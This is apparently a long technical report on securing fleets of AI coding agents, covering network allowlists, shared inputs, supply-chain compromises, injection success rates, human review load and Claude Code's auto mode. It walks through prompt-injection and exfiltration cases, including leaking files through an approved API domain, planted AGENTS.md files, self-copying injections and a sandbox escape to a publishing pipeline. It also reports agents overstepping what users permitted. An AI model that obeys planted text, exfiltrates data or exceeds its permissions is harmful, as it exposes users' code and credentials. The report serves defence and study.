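Egress control means rules on what traffic may leave a sandbox and where it may go. The usual form is a domain allowlist, a list of sites the agent may contact. A proxy or firewall blocks everything else. Companies that sell cloud agents have chosen very different defaults:

| Service | Internet access by default | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | None once the agent starts | An allowlist, a limit on the types of request, or full access |
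| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own sites and a recommended list for downloading packages | A custom list, or no firewall |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Package registries and many other developer sites | No access, a custom list, or full access |
| Cursor cloud agents | Full access | An allowlist |

Cursor warns that its default is risky because its cloud agents run every command without asking, and an attacker could trick one into uploading code. Codex has the safest default, which is no internet access, but its agents then can't download a package that the setup script missed.

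OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information without changing anything. This blocks ordinary uploads, though an agent can still send small amounts of data in the URL of a GET request. The setting also blocks Git from fetching or pushing over HTTPS, because both use POST requests.

An allowlist may not cover everything that runs in the sandbox. GitHub's firewall, for instance, applies only to processes that the agent starts.

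For a fleet, someone also has to keep the allowlists consistent. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how an administrator can set one policy for every repository and stop repositories from adding their own sites. Until an administrator does this, each repository's own settings apply. Anthropic has no central allowlist that covers every member's environments, but a company can create one shared environment for its teams to use.

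### Files that left through an approved domain

An outside researcher showed Anthropic how an agent could leak files without contacting a single forbidden site. Claude Cowork has to reach `api.anthropic.com`, because that is where its model runs, so the address was on the allowlist. The attack went like this:

1. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
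2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the workspace.
3. It uploaded them to `api.anthropic.com` with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the list and let the request through. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

A fleet's allowlist works the same way as Claude Cowork's. Placeholder credentials wouldn't have helped, because the attacker supplied their own key and didn't need the user's.

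Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to its API. The proxy lets a request through only if it carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But an agent that took over the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy, which is harder when the proxy runs on the host.

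Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations but now calls it a "capability grant". Putting a site on the list lets an agent use everything the site can do, including storing files for strangers. Tracekit Box doesn't check what an agent sends to an approved site, so a similar leak seems possible there.

By this standard, the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions is generous. It includes `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, which cover storage that anyone can rent, so an attacker could rent some and have an agent upload files to it. Package sites can also be a problem. Ghosh points out that Go's module proxy fetches code from whatever site a request names, so an agent can use it to pass data to a site that isn't on the list.

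GitHub is harder to deal with because most coding agents need it. In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos describes a sandbox that limited an agent's token and most of its requests to a few repositories. Haulos had Claude attack the sandbox every night, and Claude still found a way to post an issue in a public repository outside that group. This worked because GitHub lets any logged-in account open issues in public repositories, and the sandbox's proxy wasn't checking requests to GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main APIs.

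Haulos changed the proxy to check which repository each GraphQL request is about. Anthropic's GitHub proxy rejects all GraphQL requests. This is simpler, but breaks `gh pr` and `gh issue`, the standard commands for working with pull requests and issues.

NVIDIA's tutorial shows how easily a policy can leave a gap. Its example policy limits Git and several other programs to one repository, but a separate rule, meant for installing packages, lets Python connect to GitHub without that limit. A Python script could apparently reach any other repository the token covers. A token for only one repository would close most of that gap.

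### Permissions for an agent that fixes bugs

Suppose a company wants a fleet of agents to fix bugs, each working in one private repository. A strict but workable set of permissions might look like this:

| Access | Allowed | Blocked | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | One repository and its history | Other private repositories, credential files | It can't trace a bug into a private library kept elsewhere |
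| Bug reports | The issue, with comments from people who have write access | Other people's comments | It may miss a customer's steps for reproducing the bug |
| Writing code | One new branch | The main version, other branches, CI files | It can't fix a fault in the CI configuration |
| Pull requests | The orchestrator opens one when the agent finishes | GitHub's interfaces for programs | It can't answer reviewers or report a second bug directly |
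| The model | One provider, through a proxy that adds the key and rejects others | Other accounts and providers | Very little |
| Packages | An internal store of approved packages, read-only | Public registries | New packages have to wait for approval |
| Other websites | None | Documentation, search, file storage | It can't look up an unfamiliar error |
| Data and services | A test database with invented data | Production systems, the cloud metadata address | It can't reproduce a bug that appears only with real data |

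The agent needs only one GitHub permission, which is to write code in the repository it is working on. The token that grants this permission can stay outside the sandbox, in a proxy that allows only the requests Git needs to fetch from and push to that repository. The same permission would let the agent publish releases through GitHub's interfaces, but the proxy blocks those requests.

Limiting an agent to one branch takes a rule on GitHub that applies to the app the agents use, because neither the token nor the proxy enforces that limit. Anthropic warns that a branch rule doesn't block a session's push if the connected account can bypass it, as administrators' accounts often can.

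The agent isn't allowed to edit CI files because it could use them to run its code outside the sandbox, with CI's secrets and possibly open internet access. GitHub requires a separate permission before an app can change the files that define its CI jobs, so the company can block these edits by not granting it. Code the agent writes in other files can still run in CI when the tests run, so CI also needs network limits and as few secrets as possible. Tracekit Box is stricter because the agent can't push at all, and a person must explicitly consent before its patch can change a CI file.

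Some of these restrictions hinder the agent much more than others. Blocking the metadata address or other model accounts should hardly affect a bug fix. Blocking other repositories could make some bugs impossible to fix, and blocking documentation matters most when a library has changed since the model's training. The company could add read-only access to one related repository or keep a copy of the documentation inside the sandbox, neither of which gives the agent a new place to send data. None of the sources measured how many fewer bugs agents fix under limits like these, so a company would have to test this on its own backlog.

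A team can start with strict network rules and see what they block. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. NVIDIA's sandbox logs each blocked request, and an operator can change its network rules while the agent is running. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a second agent drafts the new rule from the log, and a person checks it before it takes effect. That person should check whether the agent needs the new address and what else access to it would allow.

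## How can one malicious input affect many agents?

The number of agents an attacker can mislead at once depends on how many use the same inputs. Agents in a fleet usually copy the same repository, follow the same instruction files, install the same packages and call the same tools, so someone who alters one of these can reach every agent that uses it. A narrow token or a network rule limits the damage after an agent has been misled.

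| Shared input | Who can change it | Which agents receive the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files in the repository, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` | Anyone whose change gets merged | Every agent that copies the repository afterwards |
| Issues and comments | On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | Every agent that works on the issue or finds it in a search |
| Dependencies, the outside packages that the code uses | The publisher, or a thief with the publisher's token | Every agent that installs the new version |
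| Plugins and tool servers, which connect agents to other software | Their authors, and the authors of their dependencies | Every agent that updates the plugin or calls the server |
| Saved memory | Any agent that can write to it | Every later session that loads it |

A malicious commit can reach several agents even if it is removed within minutes. In November 2026, attackers used 4,833 compromised GitHub accounts to put malicious commits in 8,093 repositories, according to a Russian news report, *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026). They then covered their tracks by restoring the original files, in one case after four minutes. The attackers weren't specifically targeting agents, though they looked for keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. A fleet that starts 1,000 sessions a day on one repository would start nearly three sessions during those four minutes, and each would keep its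 copy of the malicious files after the repository was restored.

### Code that runs and text that persuades

Malicious code, such as a harmful install script in a package, does its damage when a computer runs it, whether or not a model has read it. Malicious text, such as an instruction in a README for contributors to turn off a security setting, does nothing until a model reads it and acts on it.

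Dependency checks look for bad code by comparing a package's fingerprint with the expected one, searching lists of known malicious packages, and scanning the source for suspicious commands. Instructions written in plain English pass all of these checks. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then delivers a README containing an attacker's instructions.

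Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an attack that the security firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Someone had planted an `AGENTS.md` file that looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines but led OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Codex installed it in more than 90% of the firm's tests, although it refused a short, direct request to do so. A dependency check could have stopped this attack, because by then the package was known to be malicious. But such a check wouldn't stop a second attack, which the researchers wrote for Claude Code, because it involved no package. Their file asked only for a change of settings, which sent the user's login token to their server, and Claude made the change about half the time.

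These tests used one agent on a personal computer. In a fleet, the equivalent file would be in the repository, where every agent reads it.

Some text files also contain code that tools run. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes the Miasma worm, which added the same malicious command to seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. The command could run as soon as a developer opened the folder. An attack can also be stored outside the repository, where a scan of the repository won't find it. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on researchers who stored an attack in a DNS record, part of the internet's address system. Claude Code fetched and ran it while trying to fix an error.

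### Do pinned versions hold?

Pinning a version means telling the installer to use one exact release. This should stop a hijacked update from reaching the fleet, but pinning often covers less than people think.

The network security company Corelight found that a pinned tool server had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) explains that the pin covered only the server's own code. The launcher ignored the project's lock file, which lists every dependency with its fingerprint, and downloaded recent versions whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Twenty-three of the server's 69 packages changed, including the one that handles encryption. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers and found a similar problem in the recommended installation methods for 23 of them.

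Installing from the lock file fixed it. Corelight froze the packages on five servers this way, and all 457 starts over the next two weeks used exactly the recorded packages. But frozen packages miss security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. Someone has to regularly check and update the lock file, which one Corelight engineer does every night for the servers he maintains.

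Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports a different flaw, in how agents install plugins. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, which automatic updates would then deliver to existing users. In three of the four products, the attack didn't work for plugins hosted on GitHub. As of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, Microsoft had not, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead. AIR, the firm that found the flaw, had earlier published a test plugin that spread to more than 26,000 agents. Red Hat (2026) points out that when a plugin isn't pinned, one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

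A company also can't pin a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the operator can change it at any time. Pinning guarantees only that the content stays the same, so if the approved version contains malicious instructions, every agent will receive them.

### Two compromises and a demonstration

In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Claude to sort new issues in their GitHub repository. Anyone could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while it analysed one. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), this job had no permission to change the code. But it shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who tricked Claude into running a command could therefore plant files in the cache, wait for the publishing job to use them, and steal that job's tokens.

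The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. After getting no answer, he published it on 9 February in *Clinejection* (2026). Cline removed the job within 30 minutes, but when replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a different agent. People downloaded that version roughly 4,000 times before Cline replaced it about eight hours later, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

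The package did no serious harm, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the cache around the beginning of February and considers the issue-sorting job the thief's most likely way in, but this isn't certain. Cline has since removed that job, stopped using caches when it publishes, and given up long-lived npm tokens. It also now checks that revoked tokens no longer work.

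The other compromise involved only code. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available to users of Cursor's editor for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension tried to give the attacker a way to log in to the user's machine. The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like credentials. The security firm Phorion discovered the tampering, and Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected and planned to contact them. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic's official version, in a different marketplace, was not affected.

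OpenAI had a weakness much like Cline's, which shows that Cline's mistake was not just a small company's carelessness. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe using the text of a GitHub issue to gain control over what OpenAI could publish as its Codex package on npm, which has millions of downloads a month. An agent that labels new issues read the text and ran their code. They then escaped the agent's sandbox and used a shared cache to reach the publishing job. The researchers, who sell a tool for finding such weaknesses, did this as a demonstration, and no malicious version was released.

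In all three cases, many of the people at risk had no connection to the original repository. A fleet that updates its coding agent to the latest version at the start of every session would have installed Cline's bad release within minutes.

### From one agent to the next

An agent can also be misled by text that it never read itself. Suppose a fleet works like Cursor's browser project, in which workers report to a planner:

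1. A worker investigating a bug reads a public comment. The comment claims that the tests fail unless every developer first installs a certain helper program.
2. The worker doesn't install anything, but its report says that the helper is required.
3. The planner trusts the report because it came from one of its own workers. It adds "install the helper" to the next 50 tasks.
4. Fifty workers receive this as an instruction from their planner, which they have good reason to follow.

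By this point the comment has become an order, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Anthropic calls this trust escalation and warns about systems that trust a subagent's output more than the raw text behind it. The example is hypothetical, and none of the documented compromises worked this way.

However, OpenAI has come close to this in simulations. It trained a model called GPT-Red to invent prompt injections, and found in June 2026 that some could copy themselves. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes an email with a hidden request for the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent did both, so the next agent to read the thread would receive the same request. In another test, a false warning in a dataset got an agent to delete a report and copy the attack into a file. Both agents used GPT-5.4-mini. A third attack led an agent using GPT-5.5 through a series of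 Slack messages until it forwarded the malicious one.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, notes that OpenAI has seen no self-replicating injections outside simulated tools. OpenAI now trains its models to resist them. The conditions for such an attack are common enough, though. When Anthropic's staff discussed their phishing exercise in the company's Slack, they pasted in the prompt that had worked. Someone then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack, and staff added a marker to the thread that would show whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

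### How saved memory brings an injection back

Many agents save notes for later sessions, such as how to run a project's tests. If an agent saves a false note after reading a malicious page, the next session loads it as the agent's own knowledge. Fixing or deleting the page doesn't remove the note. If the whole fleet shares one memory, a single bad session can mislead every agent that starts afterwards.

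A malicious input can also affect many sessions by changing an agent's settings. In Forever Security's tests, the planted file got Codex to change its settings for the entire computer. Every later Codex session then ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. Giving each session a fresh sandbox would discard that change when the session ended, but not a change that the agent had saved to shared memory or that someone had merged into `AGENTS.md`.

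Anthropic expects it to become more common to check what an agent loads at startup with classifiers, small models that scan for malicious instructions. A company could also record which session each note came from, so that it can delete all the notes from a compromised session at once. It also makes sense to have a person approve each change to an instruction file, as with CI files.

### How often do injections succeed?

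Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

Results for newer models come from several tests. The Decoder reports how Anthropic's models did in a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, and Digital Applied (2026) takes a figure for coding tasks from Claude Fable 5's documentation. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a blog's analysis of OpenAI's own results for that model. The figures for the Gemini, Kimi and Nemotron models come from Gray Swan's public tracker, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

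| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions in outside content | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, 15 attacks | 2.3% |
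| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker, 15 attacks | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker, 15 attacks | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, 15 attacks | 94.3% |

The tests use different attacks, so models can be compared fairly only within the same test. In Gray Swan's tracker, the gap between models is wide enough to matter when choosing models for a fleet. Samway and colleagues got the most for their money by having a cheap model explore and plan, but in a real project that job may involve reading the most text from strangers. Using a cheap model for it could expose the most easily fooled model to attackers.

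A low score also depends on which attacks the testers thought of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with an automatic check. The test ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks worked. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product, and it succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of runs. His web page led Claude through a series of ordinary steps, without any harmful instructions, until a script that Claude itself had written loaded one of the attacker's files.

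### Why agents fail together

Suppose 1,000 agents read the same malicious issue, and the average attack has a 0.1% chance of misleading any one of them. Over many attacks, this averages out to one misled agent per attack, but that average describes any single attack poorly.

If the agents failed independently, the chance that at least one would follow the instructions is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Agents that run the same model with the same prompt tend to react to the same text in the same way. Most attacks on good models almost always fail, but a few work almost every time. The prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise worked in 24 of 25 runs, and Khan's prompt worked every time he tried it on a copy of Cline's repository.

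Suppose that one malicious text in 960 works 96% of the time and the others never work. The average success rate is still 0.1%, because 0.96 ÷ 960 = 0.001, but the one text that works would mislead about 960 of the fleet's 1,000 agents.

More generally, let q be the chance that a particular text misleads one agent. The chance that it misleads at least one of n agents is

1 − E[(1 − q)^n],

where E means the average over all the texts an attacker might send. For the same average success rate, the more q varies from text to text, the smaller this chance becomes, but the more agents fail together when an attack does work. Real fleets are probably somewhere between the two examples, since their agents have different tasks and may read the text at different points in their work. The published rates are averages, so they don't show how strongly failures cluster.

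Attackers can also practise on their own copy of the agent and send only the version that works. OpenAI's GPT-Red did this, refining its attacks on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the real machine then cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. The success rate after many attempts is therefore more relevant to a fleet than the rate for one attempt, even if the fleet only ever sees one.

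Running agents on more than one model might prevent a single text from misleading all of them. Forever Security needed a completely different file to fool Claude than the one that had fooled Codex. But an attacker who needs to fool only one agent could target the model that is easiest to fool.

### Keeping strangers' text away from powerful agents

Since no current model resists every injection, the safer approach is to ensure that an agent reading public text can't do much. Here is how a fleet might handle bug reports from strangers:

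1. A reader agent receives the report. It has no shell, no secrets and no permission to change anything.
2. It fills in a form with fixed choices: the type of problem, the version number, and the affected file, chosen from a list of files that exist.
3. Ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't on the form.
4. A second agent, which can write code, receives the form but never the report.

An attacker can still make the agent that reads untrusted content give wrong answers and waste the second agent's time. But it's hard to fit a new instruction into a form that accepts only a file name and a number. Adding a free-text summary field would remove most of this protection, because the summary could repeat the attacker's instructions. Anthropic similarly recommends having subagents read untrusted content and return structured facts instead of raw text.

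The form also leaves out error messages and reproduction steps, which the second agent may well need. None of the sources measured how often agents fail to fix a bug without them. If the writing agent has to see the original report, the orchestrator should treat that agent and everything it produces as exposed to the attacker. It should limit the agent's token permissions, restrict its network access, and block it from writing to shared caches or memory. A planner that reads the agent's report should trust it no more than the public text the agent read.

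Scanning text before an agent reads it is a useful extra defence. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic passes tool results through a classifier, though this adds some delay and doesn't catch everything. Anthropic prefers to check at this stage because the log of a successful attack may show only a normal-looking, authorised request.

Giving an agent read-only access to the repository isn't enough. Cline's issue-sorting job already had read-only access to the code, but it also had a shell and a shared cache. Khan recommended removing the shell and the file-editing tools, which would have stopped the attack before Claude could run the attacker's command. Keeping the cache out of the publishing job would have protected the tokens even if Claude had run the command. He also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name with their own token. Someone who stole that token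 could still have released a bad nightly version, but it would not have reached everyone who installed Cline's command-line tool.

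## How much agent-written code can people review?

An agent can still write a bug when its access token has narrow permissions and its input contains no hostile text. Most organisations rely on a person to catch the bug before the code merges. An orchestrator can start a hundred more agents in minutes, much faster than an organisation can hire reviewers who know the code.

### Review as a queue

Suppose a team can review 12 pull requests a day. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of how long each one will take. In its simplest model, called M/M/1, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

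W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews the team can finish in a day and λ is the average number of pull requests that arrive.

| Arrivals per day | Share of the team's capacity in use | Average time in days | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0.17 | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.33 | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 | 23 |
| 12 or more | 100% | No stable value | Keeps growing |

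Going from nine arrivals a day to 11 triples the time. At 15 a day, the backlog grows by three pull requests every day.

The first M means that pull requests arrive at random times around a steady average rate. The second means that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The 1 means that the team reviews one pull request at a time. The model also assumes that each pull request needs one review, that nobody withdraws one, and that reviewers don't speed up when the queue gets long.

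Some of these assumptions hardly matter. Four reviewers who each finish three pull requests a day have the same limit of 12, and at 11 arrivals the average time is 1.2 days instead of one. The order of review doesn't change the average either, unless reviewers pick the quick ones first. (Real queues can be checked for this: *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) compares the order in which security advisories arrive with the order in which GitHub reviews them.)

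Repeat reviews matter much more. If a quarter of all reviews end in a request for changes, and the agent resubmits each time, nine new pull requests a day become 12 reviews a day (9 ÷ 0.75), which is already the team's limit.

If 22 teams like this one split Stripe's roughly 260 minion pull requests a day equally, the average time would be five and a half days. With 29 teams, it would be a third of a day.

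### How much faster can a team get?

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, describes how much a computation gains from more processors. The part that has to run one step at a time sets the limit. For agents, that part is human judgement:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here S is the speed-up, s is the share of the original work that needs human judgement, and n is the number of agents. If a 100-hour project includes 20 hours of judgement, ten agents cut the other 80 hours to eight, so the project takes 28 hours and is 3.6 times as fast. A hundred agents make it 4.8 times as fast, and the speed-up stays below five however many agents are used.

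Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the other 80 hours divide perfectly and that using agents adds no extra checking. If people needed 30 hours to judge the agents' work instead of 20, the ceiling would drop to 3.3.

The share of work that agents can't speed up may also be larger than 20%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code takes up roughly 25–35% of software development, and the rest is review, requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If agents sped up only the writing and testing, a team could work at most 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Agents can also do some of the debugging and documentation, so the real limit is probably higher.

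Some developers have already reached the limit of how much agent-written code they can review. Electric's *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, on why he starts parallel agents less often than he used to: "it's only so much my mind can review!"

### What happened to agents' pull requests

The queue model describes what happens if people review everything. To study what people actually do, researchers mostly use AIDev, a dataset that began with 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents, up to June 2025. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) report in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* that GitHub Copilot finished half its jobs within 13 minutes. One developer submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, or about 55 a day, compared with 176 written without agents in three years.

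Projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. This comparison covers only 1.6% of the dataset. It includes 7,122 agent pull requests from 856 repositories with at least 500 stars, plus 6,628 human pull requests from the same group of repositories.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, as a share of those decided | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6,628 | 76.8% | 83% | 3.9 hours |
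| OpenAI Codex | 2,686 | 65.3% | 75% | 0.3 hours |
| Devin | 2,729 | 48.9% | 50% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,462 | 38.2% | 54% | 17.2 hours |
| Cursor | 144 | 51.4% | 71% | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Code | 101 | 52.5% | 62% | 6.9 hours |

Nearly 30% of Copilot's pull requests were neither merged nor rejected, presumably because they were still open. Leaving out undecided pull requests narrows the gap for most agents but doesn't close it.

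The choice of sample makes a big difference. Codex wrote 90% of the full dataset but only 38% of the agent pull requests in this comparison. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code pull requests, compared with 52.5% here. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev doesn't separate agents that worked alone from agents that a developer steered. The newer version of the dataset, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), is about twice as large, but it stops at 1 August 2025, so it predates all of today's models.

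Codex's median of 18 minutes doesn't look like the result of an overloaded review queue. Many pull requests were probably never queued for review, since 58.2% of the agent pull requests in the comparison had no explicit review. The same was true of 75.3% of the human ones, so skipping review didn't begin with agents.

In newer data, pull requests are taking longer to merge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers over 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 public repositories. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for humans' pull requests.

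Companies seem to have the same problem. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, reports that median review time rose fivefold as AI use increased. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani says the average only roughly doubled. The queue model predicts the average, which would double for the team that can review 12 a day if arrivals rose from six to nine.

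Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, also found that pull requests got 51% larger, which would slow down each review. It compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, so other changes between those periods could have contributed.

### How many merged changes had a human reviewer?

Estimates for 2026 run from about 56% to 88%, and a stricter definition of a reviewer gives a much lower figure.

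Amplifying's *Autonomy*, a preview of an index still in development, reports that 44.3% of merged agent pull requests in "significant" repositories had no human reviewer. A repository counts as significant if it is public and either belongs to an organisation or has at least ten stars. The sample is only 230 pull requests, from 7 May to 5 June 2026, so even if it were perfectly random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 51%.

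It also wasn't a random sample of agents' work. Amplifying took 120 pull requests per agent, each from a different repository, and then looked at the ones in significant repositories, so a project that merges thousands of agent pull requests counts no more than one that merges a few. The share without a human reviewer ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to about 67% for Claude Code, but these figures rest on even fewer pull requests.

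Agarwal and colleagues found a much lower rate. In their repositories, the share of merged agent pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written pull requests.

Much of the gap probably comes from how each source counts. The 12% gives every pull request equal weight, so busy projects dominate. When Agarwal and colleagues gave every project equal weight, as Amplifying's method roughly does, 34.5% of agent pull requests had no human review. (That figure covers the whole period, including the early months.)

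In another 40.1%, the only person in the discussion was the developer who had started the agent. In total, about 75% of agent pull requests had no second person involved, compared with 52% of human ones. The developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but was checking their own work if the agent is just a tool.

All these counts miss reviews that happen outside the pull request. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, note that a developer who checks a change in a conversation with the agent may leave no trace in the pull request. Faros AI's finding that 31% more pull requests merged without review could partly reflect such unrecorded reviews.

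### What happens to reviewers under load

More pull requests can get a reviewer without each one being read carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects for AI research and development. The median increase in code from regular contributors was 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests that used AI and to 46% on those that didn't. The drop on both kinds suggests that reviewers were short of time, not that they trusted AI in particular.

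*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people in the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half, and the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

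Yu and colleagues think reviewers had got used to approving agent-written changes. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same repositories, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents also improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a theory of these effects from a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads. They propose that people with too much to review either skim or spend more of their day reviewing. If they skim, they would understand the code less well. If they review more, they would have less time to program, which would weaken the skills they need to judge the next change. Nobody has tested the theory yet, and people who write about their work online may not be typical.

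### What does a 93% approval rate mean?

A permission prompt requires much less review, since the user approves one command instead of a finished change. The approval rate for Claude Code's prompts had risen from 93% to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

This doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads every one will approve 97. Telling careful users from careless ones requires knowing what they do with a dangerous command.

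Users do seem to pay attention to some things. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act without asking about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more. Experienced users may be watching the work as a whole instead of each step.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

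This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% figure. Still, the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the decline.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode checks actions in place of most permission prompts:

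1. Claude can read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check.
2. Before most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a classifier gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If it flags an action, it looks at the action again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. After a block, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running unattended, it stops.

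The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into approving something.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions, in which Claude went further than the user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

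The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. Employees or later checks had noticed all 52, so the sample leaves out any actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite the branch's history.

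Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It does worse when permission is unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what was permitted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

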